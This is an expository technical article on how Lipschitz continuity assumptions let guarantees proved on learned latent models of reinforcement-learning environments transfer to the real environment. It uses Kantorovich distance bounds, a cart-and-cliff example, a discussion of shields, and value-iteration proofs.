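# Lipschitz continuity assumptions behind guarantee-transfer bounds for learned models

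## Learned models, guarantees and Lipschitz continuity

A guarantee-transfer bound is an inequality that lets an engineer prove something about a learned model of an environment and then assert a slightly weaker version of it about the environment itself. Robots, vehicles and software agents mostly act in places for which nobody has exact equations, so people fit a model to recorded experience and analyse the model instead. The bound quantifies how much weaker the guarantee becomes. Most such bounds assume Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change by requiring that its outputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between its inputs.

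### Decision processes, policies and latent models

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, a reward at each step, and a discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards as a function of the starting state:

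$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Safety work often defines "value" instead as the probability that a run meets a specification such as "reach the exit and never touch a bad state". Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, use a discounted version in which a success at step t counts as γ^t, which gives the plain probability when γ = 1. Under both definitions, value is a function from states to numbers, so the same kind of bound can apply to both.

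Real states are often too large to reason about. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Atari games, where one screen is an array of 33,600 numbers, although the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong. An encoder φ, usually a neural network, maps each real state to a much smaller latent state. A latent model is a learned MDP over those latent states, with its own transitions and rewards. A policy defined on latent states can still act in the real world, because the agent encodes what it observes and then looks up the action.

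Gelada and colleagues train such a model to minimize two losses. The reward loss is the difference between the real reward and the reward predicted from the latent state. The transition loss is the distance between the encoded real next state and the next latent state that the model predicts from the encoded current state. Because outcomes are usually random, this must be a distance between probability distributions, most often the Kantorovich distance (the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other).

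### From the model to the real system

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* starts from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward. The method learns a latent model with finitely many states and a simplified policy that acts on it. This model is small enough for a model checker, a program that computes the probability that an MDP meets a logical specification. An error bound computed from the two losses then transfers the result to the original environment.

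Suppose the checker computes a probability of 0.97 that the policy reaches its target safely in the latent model. If the bound limits the gap to 0.02, the real probability is at least 0.95. If the bound limits the gap only to 1, it guarantees nothing about the real probability, however accurate the checker's result. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*: formal reasoning on a latent model yields guarantees only if the approximation error is bounded.

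A learned model can be wrong in the very states that a new policy visits. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an environment with a region that the data-collecting policy almost never enters. Because that region contributes little to the losses, the model may assign a reward of 20 to a state there whose true reward is negative, and the best policy in the model then goes straight to it. In a warehouse example from *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), a delivery robot finds a rarely used shortcut that the model predicts is safe, but forklifts absent from the training data are driving through it. Checks against the model itself may miss such errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that for safety values trained on imagined trajectories, a small residual error may only mean that the value function agrees with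 the wrong model.

A latent model can predict latent states perfectly and still be misleading about safety. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system with two coordinates and an encoder that keeps only the first. The hidden coordinate grows exponentially, never influences the visible one, and lowers the true safety score as it grows. The system stays safe forever if the hidden coordinate starts at zero, but becomes arbitrarily unsafe if it starts slightly above zero. Latent states and actions are identical in both runs, so no monitor that receives only these can tell the runs apart, even though the latent model has zero prediction error.

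When the discarded part of the state settles on its own, Mootz and colleagues prove a transfer bound with two margins, one for the latent model's error and one for how much true safety varies among states that the encoder merges. If the safety score were used as the reward, the reward loss of Gelada and colleagues would detect the failure, because no function of the latent state could predict that score. A bound that tracks only the motion of the latent state would not detect it.

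### Shields

A shield is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place it either before the learning agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it corrects only actions that would violate the specification. To keep a car from driving off a cliff, for example, a shield must rule out every state from which braking would come too late, so it needs some description of how the car moves. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield from a coarse model that has to be conservative with respect to the real environment.

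Such a model is rarely available, so people now build shields from learned ones. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. They estimate these probabilities from transition counts as the agent explores, and recompute the shield as the data grow. The shield allows an action if the chance of staying safe over a fixed number of steps is high enough, assuming the best choices afterwards. If no action passes, it allows those nearly as safe as the safest one.

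Whether a shield allows an action can depend on how it treats uncertainty. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst case and blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that shields built from single best estimates can violate safety. Their shield guards against every model in a set that contains the true one with high confidence. More generally, an approximate safety model supports provable safety if formal guarantees on its accuracy are available (*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, 2026).

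*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) presents a shield for agents that steer from camera images. The shield simulates possible futures in a learned latent model and hands control to a backup policy when too many of them are unsafe. Counting visits works when there are finitely many states and the agent returns to each often, but an agent in a continuous space will hardly ever visit exactly the same state twice. Data about one state can then inform a guarantee about its neighbours only if something limits how much can change between them. Lipschitz continuity is the standard way to impose such a limit.

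### Lipschitz continuity and its relatives

Take a function f, and write d_in for the distance between two of its inputs and d_out for the distance between two of its outputs. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance that it produces (strictly the supremum, since no single pair need attain it):

$$K(f) = \sup_{x \neq y} \; \frac{d_{\text{out}}(f(x),\,f(y))}{d_{\text{in}}(x,\,y)}$$

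A function is K-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs, and Lipschitz continuous if this holds for some finite K. For a function of one variable, this means that if two lines with slopes K and −K are drawn through any point on the graph, the whole graph stays between them, in the wedges that open to the left and right.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, work out the Lipschitz constant for a robot on a grid with obstacles. If two robots on neighbouring squares receive the same command, an obstacle can stop one while the other moves, leaving them two squares apart, so the constant is 2. They also prove that the constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants, so a 3-Lipschitz encoder followed by a 2-Lipschitz policy gives a map from real states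 to actions that is at worst 6-Lipschitz.

Several neighbouring conditions are easy to confuse with this one.

Continuity requires outputs to converge as inputs converge, but it doesn't limit how fast outputs change relative to inputs. For example, √x is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in x. This ratio grows without limit closer to zero, so √x is not Lipschitz on that interval.

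Differentiability means that a function has a slope at every point. It neither implies Lipschitz continuity nor follows from it. The absolute value |x| is 1-Lipschitz but has a corner at zero, so it has no derivative there. The function x² has a derivative everywhere, but between x and x + 1 it rises by 2x + 1, so no single Lipschitz constant K works on the whole line.

A function is locally Lipschitz if it is Lipschitz near each point, with a constant that may differ from point to point. One example is x², whose constant between −5 and 5 is 10. A locally Lipschitz function is Lipschitz on any closed and bounded range of inputs, though the constant may be too large to be useful.

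Hölder continuity bounds the change in output by a constant times a power of the input distance: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^α, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition. The square root satisfies it with α = 1/2 and C = 1, so an input error of 0.01 can shift the output by at most 0.1. The effect of a small error is still limited, but it can be larger than a Lipschitz condition with a moderate constant would allow.

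A yes-or-no function such as "1 if x is below 10 m, otherwise 0" has none of these properties. For two inputs a millimetre apart on either side of 10 m, the ratio of output change to input change is 1,000 per metre. For inputs a micrometre apart, it is a million per metre.

### A cart and a cliff

A cart is on a straight track at position x, in metres. Each action a moves it to x + a. The learned model has a bias of 1 cm and predicts x + a − 0.01. There is a cliff at x = 10. If the cart starts at x = 0 and makes 50 moves of 20 cm each, the model predicts that it will end at 9.5, half a metre from the cliff, but the real cart ends at the edge.

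If the reward varies smoothly with position, how far can the return predicted by the model be from the real one? How much of that bound still holds if all that matters is whether the cart has gone over the edge, which changes abruptly at a single point? How does the bound change if a shield brakes the cart near the edge, so that two carts a millimetre apart may receive quite different actions?

### Which functions have to be Lipschitz

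A Lipschitz continuity assumption is incomplete unless it names the function it applies to. For each of the seven candidates, the cart has a harmless version and a version with a jump.

| Function | Lipschitz version | Version with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Real dynamics | x + a, constant 1 in x | A spring at x = 5 that throws the cart 1 m forward |
| Latent dynamics | x + a − 0.01, constant 1 in x | A model that switches between two fitted formulas at x = 5 |
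| Reward | −\|x − 9\|, for parking near 9 m, constant 1 | A fixed fine for any position past the edge |
| Value function | Standing still under that parking reward: constant 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99 | Probability that a cart standing still is safe |
| Encoder | x itself, constant 1 | x rounded to the nearest metre |
| Policy | a = 0.1(9 − x), constant 0.1 | Advance 20 cm if x is below 9, otherwise stop |
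| Safety measure | 10 − x, the distance left, constant 1 | The label "safe" or "unsafe" |

The bounds differ in which functions they assume to be Lipschitz. Asadi and colleagues bound the value error by assuming Lipschitz reward and dynamics, and their bound uses the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the real and learned dynamics. Gelada and colleagues require the latent reward and latent transitions to be Lipschitz, but not the real environment or the encoder. They mostly assume that the constant of the latent transitions is below 1/γ, which keeps nearby latent states from drifting apart too quickly. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* the latent space is discrete, so an encoder that splits a continuous range of states between several latent states must be discontinuous somewhere. Mootz and colleagues use a safety score on latent states with a bounded slope, because the slope bound converts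 the error of the latent model into a loss of safety.

Other bounds assume that the value function itself is Lipschitz. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) requires this of the model's continuation value, the expected reward still to come after the next step. It treats this condition as essential because, if the value function jumps, a small error in predicted position can cause a large error in value. Lipschitz reward and dynamics do not guarantee a Lipschitz value function, and *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) contains a counterexample.

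A corollary in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) assumes that the expected value of the next state, under the learned model, is Lipschitz in the current state, but its proof uses the Lipschitz constant of the value function itself. The first condition does not imply the second, because random noise in the transitions can smooth an average over next states even when the value function has a jump, for example where the reward or the policy changes abruptly. A reader who wants to apply the bound to the cart should check that the value function is Lipschitz.

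## How the Kantorovich distance turns model error into value error

A transition loss is a distance, but a guarantee concerns value, which is measured in reward or probability. Every value-difference bound therefore needs a factor that converts distance into value. That factor is a Lipschitz constant, and with the Kantorovich distance the conversion takes one step, because the expected values of a K-Lipschitz function under two distributions differ by at most K times the Kantorovich distance between them.

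### Moving probability mass

A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution over pairs (x, y) in which x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q. It amounts to a transport plan, since it fixes how much probability mass goes from each x to each y. The Kantorovich distance is the average distance that mass travels under the cheapest plan:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\lambda \in \Gamma(P,Q)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\lambda}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

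Here Γ(P, Q) is the set of all couplings and d is the distance between states.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi et al.) illustrates this with an environment that moves the state up or down by a fixed amount, each with probability one half, and a model that has the amount slightly wrong. Suppose the real step is 5 cm and the model's is 6 cm. A transport plan that matches up with up and down with down moves all the probability mass by 1 cm, while one that matches up with down moves it by 11 cm. The Kantorovich distance is the smallest average movement any plan can achieve, which is 1 cm here, and it shrinks to zero as the model's step approaches 5 cm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which standard maximum-likelihood training minimizes, is infinite here unless the model's step is exactly 5 cm.

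Finding the optimal transport plan can take a lot of computation, so people often train with a quantity that is easier to compute. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange et al.) uses the average distance between the real next state and next states that the model draws independently of it. Independent draws are one possible coupling, so this average is never below the Kantorovich distance, but it can be well above it. In the example, the average is 6 cm (1 cm half the time and 11 cm the other half), and it would be 5 cm even for a perfect model with a 5 cm step. A bound that uses this average is still valid but weaker.

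If the environment and the model are both deterministic, each distribution is a single point and only one plan exists, so W is the ordinary distance between the two points. Gelada and colleagues assume determinism in their experiments. The cart and its model are also deterministic, and W is 1 cm at every position.

### The dual form

The distance has an equivalent formula, known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Take a function f from states to numbers and compare its average under P with its average under Q. The Kantorovich distance is the largest difference that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce:

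$$W(P,Q) = \sup_{K(f)\le 1} \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q} f(y)\Big|$$

The difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages under the two distributions is at most W. Under any coupling, this difference is the average of f(x) − f(y), which cannot exceed the average of d(x, y) because f is 1-Lipschitz. W is the smallest such average distance over all couplings, so it also bounds the difference. The harder part of the theorem is that some 1-Lipschitz function attains W. In the example, the distance from the starting point is one such function. Its average is 5 cm in the real environment and 6 cm in the model, so no coupling has an average distance below 1 cm.

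Now suppose f is K-Lipschitz for some other K. Dividing f by K makes it 1-Lipschitz, and multiplying back gives

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P} f - \mathbb{E}_{Q} f\Big| \le K \cdot W(P,Q)$$

The Lipschitz assumption enters the value-difference bound through this inequality. If f is a value function, the left side is the error in expected value from using the wrong next-state distribution. The right side is the Lipschitz constant of f times the transition loss.

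If f jumps, as a yes-or-no function does at the cliff edge, it has no finite Lipschitz constant K and the step fails. If the real cart is at 10.005 m and the predicted cart is at 9.995 m, on opposite sides of the edge, W is 1 cm but the averages of f differ by 1.

The inequality can also be loose, because it uses nothing about f except K. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) proposed training a model on its effect on value, by minimizing the worst error in expected value over a chosen class of value functions. The motive is that some model errors are harmless. If every state has the same value, for example, any model gives the correct expected value. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) showed that for the class of all C-Lipschitz functions, this loss equals (C·W)², so minimizing it is the same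 as minimizing the Kantorovich distance. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) discusses this result alongside extensions of the simulation lemma, an older theorem by Kearns and Singh that relates one-step model error to value error in MDPs with discrete states.

The equivalence is a point in favour of the Kantorovich distance, but it also means the bound can be loose. The class includes every function with the given Lipschitz constant, however little it resembles the task's value function. If that value function is steep in only a few places and the model is accurate there, the true error can be far smaller than K·W.

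### The value gap, line by line

Take a policy π defined on latent states. Write Q(s, a) for the expected discounted reward from taking action a in the real state s and following π afterwards, and Q̄(φ(s), a) for the same quantity in the latent model, starting from the encoded state. Bars mark the model's versions throughout. The two losses, in their worst-case form, are

$$L_R = \sup_{s,a}\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|, \qquad L_P = \sup_{s,a} W\big(\phi P(\cdot|s,a),\, \bar P(\cdot|\phi(s),a)\big)$$

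where φP is the distribution of the encoded real next state.

Each Q is an immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so

$$Q-\bar Q = R-\bar R + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\bar P}\,\bar V(z)\Big)$$

The bracket contains two different functions under two different distributions, so duality does not apply yet. To separate them, add and subtract V̄(φ(s′)), the value in the model of the encoded real next state:

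$$Q-\bar Q = \underbrace{R-\bar R}_{\text{reward error}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')-\bar V(\phi(s'))\big]}_{\text{gap carried over from the next state}} + \underbrace{\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\,\bar V(\phi(s'))-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\bar P}\,\bar V(z)\Big)}_{\text{transition error}}$$

The reward error is at most L_R by definition. The transition error now comes from taking the expectation of a single function, V̄, under two distributions that are at most L_P apart. If V̄ is K_V-Lipschitz, this error is at most γK_V L_P by duality.

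The carried-over gap is the original problem one step later. V and V̄ are averages of Q and Q̄ over the actions of the same policy, so they cannot differ by more than the largest gap between Q and Q̄ anywhere. Call that largest gap G. Putting the pieces together,

$$G \le L_R + \gamma G + \gamma K_V L_P \quad\Longrightarrow\quad G \le \frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

The rearrangement is valid only if G is finite, which bounded rewards would ensure. Each step of a run adds a new reward error and a new transition error, discounted by when they occur, and summing the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

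The constant K_V comes from a similar sum. Start the model from two latent states a distance d apart, and let K_R and K_P be the Lipschitz constants of its rewards and transitions under the policy. The expected rewards differ by at most K_R d at first, by at most K_R K_P d a step later, by at most K_R K_P² d the step after that, and so on. Discounting and adding gives

$$K_V = K_R\big(1+\gamma K_P+(\gamma K_P)^2+\dots\big) = \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}$$

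provided that γK_P is below 1.

The derivation does not require a small latent space. Gelada and colleagues point out that letting φ be the identity turns the result into a bound for ordinary models that predict full states. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* gets a similar bound without solving a recursion. It bounds the value gap by the one-step errors, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action, and then applies duality to each error separately.

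### Errors over many steps

The recursion gives a total but hides how the error grows during a run. An earlier theorem by Asadi and colleagues, from their paper on Lipschitz models, makes this visible. Suppose that from any state and under any action the model's next-state distribution is within Δ of the real one. Run the real system and the model for n steps with the same fixed sequence of actions, feeding the model its own predictions, and let δ(n) be the Kantorovich distance between the two resulting state distributions. Then

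$$\delta(n) \le \Delta\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bar K^{\,i}, \qquad \bar K = \min\{K_F, K_T\}$$

where K_F is the Lipschitz constant of the model's dynamics and K_T that of the real dynamics.

The proof compares both runs with a hybrid that follows the real system for n − 1 steps and the model for the last one. The hybrid and the pure model run share their last step, which they apply to distributions δ(n − 1) apart, so they end at most K_F δ(n − 1) apart. The hybrid and the real run enter the last step with the same distribution and differ only in that step, so they end at most Δ apart. By the triangle inequality,

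$$\delta(n) \le K_F\,\delta(n-1)+\Delta$$

and repeating this down to the first step produces the sum. A hybrid with n − 1 model steps followed by one real step gives the same result with K_T in place of K_F. Both inequalities hold, so the smaller constant is the one that counts.

Asadi and colleagues describe random dynamics as a random choice among deterministic functions, with probabilities that may depend on the action but not on the state. K_F is the largest Lipschitz constant among these functions. If two runs draw the same function, states a distance d apart end up at most K_F d apart, and this shared draw provides the coupling required for the proof. Gelada and colleagues note that their proof does not use this decomposition.

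For the cart, K̄ is 1 and the sum is nΔ, or half a metre after 50 steps, which equals the model's prediction error at the cliff. With K̄ = 0.9, the error would never exceed 10Δ, or 10 cm, however long the run. With K̄ = 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is 11.6 m.

The theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions. A policy that reacts to the state will choose different actions in the two runs once they drift apart, so the constants then have to describe the dynamics with the policy built in. Asadi and colleagues do this for their value bound by considering a process with only one action. They also assume that the reward function is known exactly and K_R-Lipschitz. Discounting the n-step errors and adding them up gives

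$$\big|V(s)-\hat V(s)\big| \le K_R\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\delta(n) \le \frac{\gamma K_R\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\bar K)}$$

This is Gelada and colleagues' bound with L_R = 0 and L_P = Δ, except that K̄ may be the real system's constant if that is smaller.

The theorem as printed requires K̄ to lie between 0 and 1/2, which would exclude the cart. The proof doesn't use this restriction. Swapping the order of summation gives

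$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bar K^{\,i} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\bar K^{\,i}\,\frac{\gamma^{i+1}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\bar K)}$$

and the sum converges whenever γK̄ is below 1. At γ = 0.99 this allows K̄ up to about 1.0101. One intermediate line of the printed proof does divide by 1 − K̄, which is undefined at K̄ = 1, but the swapped sum avoids that division and holds there too.

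### The cart's error in numbers

Suppose the cart stands still at 9 m, with the parking reward −|x − 9|. The real cart receives a reward of 0 at every step, so its value is 0. The model's bias moves the predicted cart back 1 cm per step, so after t steps the model predicts a position 0.01t metres short of 9 m and a reward of −0.01t.

The model's reward function is exact, so L_R = 0, and L_P = 0.01. Both K_R and K_P are 1, and γ is 0.99, so K_V = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound is

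$$\frac{0.99\times 100\times 0.01}{1-0.99} = 99$$

The actual gap is the discounted sum of the drift:

$$0.01\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}t\,\gamma^t = \frac{0.01\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{0.0099}{0.0001} = 99$$

The bound equals the actual value error, so no better bound is possible from these constants alone. An error of 1 cm per step lowers the value by 99 units here because it accumulates and the discount factor gives weight to hundreds of later steps. Staying a metre from the target forever would lower it by 100.

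Asadi and colleagues prove in their appendix that this happens whenever the dynamics are linear, the reward is linear and the model is off by a constant. Keeping γ = 0.99, a reward slope of 1 per metre and an error of 1 cm, but varying the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, the formula gives:

| Lipschitz constant of the dynamics | Largest possible error in value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 |
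| 1 | 99 |
| 1.005 | 196 |
| 1.01 | 9,900 |
| 1.02 | no finite limit |

A linear system reaches every finite entry. A 1% change in K_P causes the jump from 99 to 9,900, so a rough estimate of K_P may be useless when K_P is close to 1/γ.

The bound is still a worst case, and other errors of the same size can cause a much smaller value gap. Suppose the cart alternates between moving 20 cm forward and 20 cm back, well short of the 9 m mark, and the model predicts each move 1 cm too short. The losses and Lipschitz constants are unchanged, so the bound is still 99. But the errors cancel every second step, so the predicted position is never off by more than 1 cm and the true gap is about 0.5. The bound doesn't reflect this cancellation because its derivation limits the size of each error but ignores its sign.

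### Everywhere or on average

The losses so far have been worst cases over all states and actions, so the bound holds for every state and action. It also limits the value lost by choosing a policy inside the model. Gelada and colleagues show that the latent model's optimal policy falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound, where K_V is now the Lipschitz constant of the model's optimal value function. The factor is two because the model may overestimate the value of its own optimal policy and also underestimate the value of the best real one.

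Nobody can measure a worst case over a large state space from a finite sample, though. The local version of Gelada and colleagues replaces it with an average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the long run, its stationary distribution ξ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\xi}\big|Q(s,a)-\bar Q(\phi(s),a)\big| \le \frac{L_R^{\xi}+\gamma K_V L_P^{\xi}}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof differs only in its treatment of the carried-over gap. If the current state follows the stationary distribution, so does the next one. The average gap one step later therefore equals the average gap now, and the recursion can be solved as before.

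These averages suit neural networks, which train on samples. Gelada and colleagues tested the losses on a simulated agent that earns reward for running clockwise around a ring. They sampled runs of 1,000 steps, replayed the same actions in the latent model and compared the rewards. As training reduced the losses, the measured difference between real and predicted reward fell too.

But an average gap only weakly constrains the gap in any single state. If the average is 0.02 and the policy spends 1% of its time in a certain state, the gap there could be as large as 2, provided it is zero everywhere else. Gelada and colleagues accordingly warn that values may be inaccurate in states the policy rarely visits, and those may be the states that matter most for safety. The average is also taken over the visits of the policy being evaluated, so an average over data from an older policy does not qualify.

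### Policies near the one that collected the data

That last restriction is awkward for anyone who wants to use a model to improve a policy. The data come from the old policy, and the open question is how well the model predicts the return of a new one. Delgrange and colleagues answer it in *Deep SPI* for new policies that stay close to the old one. Let π_b be the policy that collected the data and π̄ the new latent policy. Write ρ for the expected discounted reward from the initial state, in the real environment M or in the model M̄. Their theorem states that

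$$\big|\rho(\bar\pi\circ\phi, M)-\rho(\bar\pi,\bar M)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{AEL}(\pi_b)\cdot\frac{L_R/\gamma+K_V L_P}{1/D-\gamma}$$

where both losses are averages over the old policy's own data, AEL is its average episode length, and D is an importance ratio.

D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action in any state. An average over the new policy's actions equals an average over the old policy's actions with each action reweighted by its ratio, so the new policy's average loss is at most D times the measured one. The same factor multiplies the carried-over gap. If G now denotes the average gap over the states in the old data, the recursion becomes

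$$G \le D\,(L_R+\gamma K_V L_P)+\gamma D\,G$$

and solving it puts 1/D − γ where 1 − γ stood before. With D = 1 this is the local bound again. As D approaches 1/γ the denominator goes to zero, so the theorem requires D to stay below that value. At γ = 0.99 no action may become more than about 1% likelier, and a ratio of 1.005 already doubles the bound. At γ = 0.9 the limit is a more comfortable 11%. The new policy must also keep the same set of possible actions in each state and must not make any of them too much less likely.

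This condition deals with the earlier example from *Deep SPI*, in which the best policy in the model goes straight to a region the old policy almost never entered. If the old policy enters that region once in 10,000 opportunities, then at γ = 0.99 the new one may enter it at most about 1.01 times in 10,000. The model can therefore be completely wrong about the region without doing much damage in a single update.

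The bound includes the episode length because the recursion gives an average gap, whereas a guarantee usually concerns the initial state. Dividing the average by the share of time spent in that state would bound the gap there, but in a continuous space this share may be zero. Delgrange and colleagues therefore assume that the task is episodic: every run eventually reaches a special reset state, which earns no reward and leads back to the start. If episodes last 200 steps on average, the process spends one step in 200 in the reset state, so the gap there is at most 200 times the average. The initial state comes one step after the reset state, so its gap is larger by a factor of 1/γ, which is why the bound contains L_R/γ and K_V L_P rather than L_R and γK_V L_P. The encoder must also keep the reset state separate from all others.

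As before, K_V = K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_R and K_P come from the latent model under the new policy. K_V can therefore change with each update even if the losses stay the same.

The same theorem also guarantees improvement. Applying it to the new policy, and to the old one with D = 1, shows that the real gain in return is at least the gain predicted by the model minus the sum of the two bounds. The practical algorithm does not strictly enforce the limit on D. It builds on PPO, a common training method that removes the incentive to change action probabilities beyond a set range, and includes the model losses in the same mechanism. On 57 Atari games with random action repeats, Delgrange and colleagues found that this algorithm reached lower transition losses than PPO with the losses of Gelada and colleagues added on.

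The bound can be uninformative even when losses are low. For the cart, with K_V = 100, L_P = 0.01, an exact reward, episodes of 200 steps and D = 1, the bound is 20,000. If rewards lie between −10 and 0, no two values can differ by more than 1,000, so the bound rules out nothing. Lowering it to 1 would require an average error per step of half a micrometre, whereas the global bound reaches 1 with a worst-case error of about a tenth of a millimetre.

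## When a value function is Lipschitz

Every bound in the previous section multiplies the transition loss by K_V, the Lipschitz constant of a value function. The formula K_V = K_R/(1 − γK_P) came from following one policy from two nearby states. The optimal policy needs a separate argument, because its action can change abruptly between nearby states. If a cart may park at either 3 m or 9 m, its best move is backwards at 5.99 m and forwards at 6.01 m. The optimal value function is still Lipschitz if rewards and dynamics are Lipschitz and γK_P is below 1.

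### A proof by value iteration

Value iteration computes the optimal value function by planning one step further ahead in each round. Assume that every action is available in every state. Assume also that, for each fixed action, rewards are K_R-Lipschitz in the state and the next-state distributions of two states a distance d apart are within K_P d in Kantorovich distance. Start from V₀ = 0 and repeat

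$$Q_{n+1}(s,a) = R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}V_n(s'), \qquad V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a Q_{n+1}(s,a)$$

Suppose V_n is K_n-Lipschitz, which holds for n = 0 with K₀ = 0. For the same action in two states a distance d apart, the rewards differ by at most K_R d and, by duality, the expected values of V_n differ by at most K_n K_P d. So Q_{n+1} is Lipschitz in the state, with constant K_R + γK_P K_n.

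Taking the maximum over actions does not increase this constant. Let a be the best action in s₁. It is also available in s₂, where it may not be the best, so V_{n+1}(s₂) is at least Q_{n+1}(s₂, a). Therefore

$$V_{n+1}(s_1)-V_{n+1}(s_2) \le Q_{n+1}(s_1,a)-Q_{n+1}(s_2,a) \le (K_R+\gamma K_P K_n)\,d$$

and swapping the two states gives the same limit in the other direction. It doesn't matter that s₂ has a different best action, because the comparison never uses it. At 6 m, where the parking cart's policy switches, the two moves are equally good, so the value function has a corner there and not a jump.

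The constants satisfy K_{n+1} = K_R + γK_P K_n, which gives the same geometric sum as for a fixed policy, so K_n never exceeds K_R/(1 − γK_P) when γK_P is below 1. With bounded rewards, V_n converges to the optimal value function in every state. The bound on the difference in value between two states holds for every n, so it also holds in the limit, and the optimal value function is Lipschitz with constant K_R/(1 − γK_P).

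*Lipschitz MDPs*, a set of course notes from March 2026, presents the proof in this form and applies it to a warehouse. The state is the stock level, which is negative when there is a backlog. Each period, the manager places an order and then faces random demand. Two stock levels with the same order and the same demand stay equally far apart, so K_P = 1. With an order price of 1 per unit, a holding cost of 2, a shortage cost of 5 and γ = 0.9, the notes get a constant of (1 + 5)/(1 − 0.9) = 60. The order price enters only because the notes use a single constant for changes in state and action together. Comparing the same order at two stock levels removes it and gives 50.

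The true Lipschitz constant is 20. A manager can clear a unit of backlog by ordering one more unit at a price of 1, so the shortage cost never makes the value function steep. In a very full warehouse, an extra unit costs 2 per period for a long time, for a total of nearly 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The general formula gives a valid bound, but it is two to three times too large here.

### When the available actions depend on the state

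The step with the maximum fails if the best action in s₁ is not available in s₂. Hinderer (2005), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Value Functions in Markovian Decision Processes*, handles this by using the Hausdorff distance to measure how fast the set of available actions changes with the state. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

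Suppose the action sets of two states a distance d apart are within K_A d of each other, and rewards and dynamics are Lipschitz in the action as well as the state. Then s₂ offers some action within K_A d of the one that is best in s₁. Using this substitute costs at most an extra K_Q K_A d, where K_Q is the Lipschitz constant of Q, and the recursion becomes

$$K_Q = \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P(1+K_A)}, \qquad K_V=(1+K_A)\,K_Q$$

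so the condition tightens to γK_P(1 + K_A) < 1. Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015), in *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes*, describe Hinderer's theorem in these terms. The fact underneath it appears in *Lipschitzian Estimates in Discrete-Time Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*: when a set of options changes, the optimum of a K-Lipschitz function over that set changes by at most K times the Hausdorff distance.

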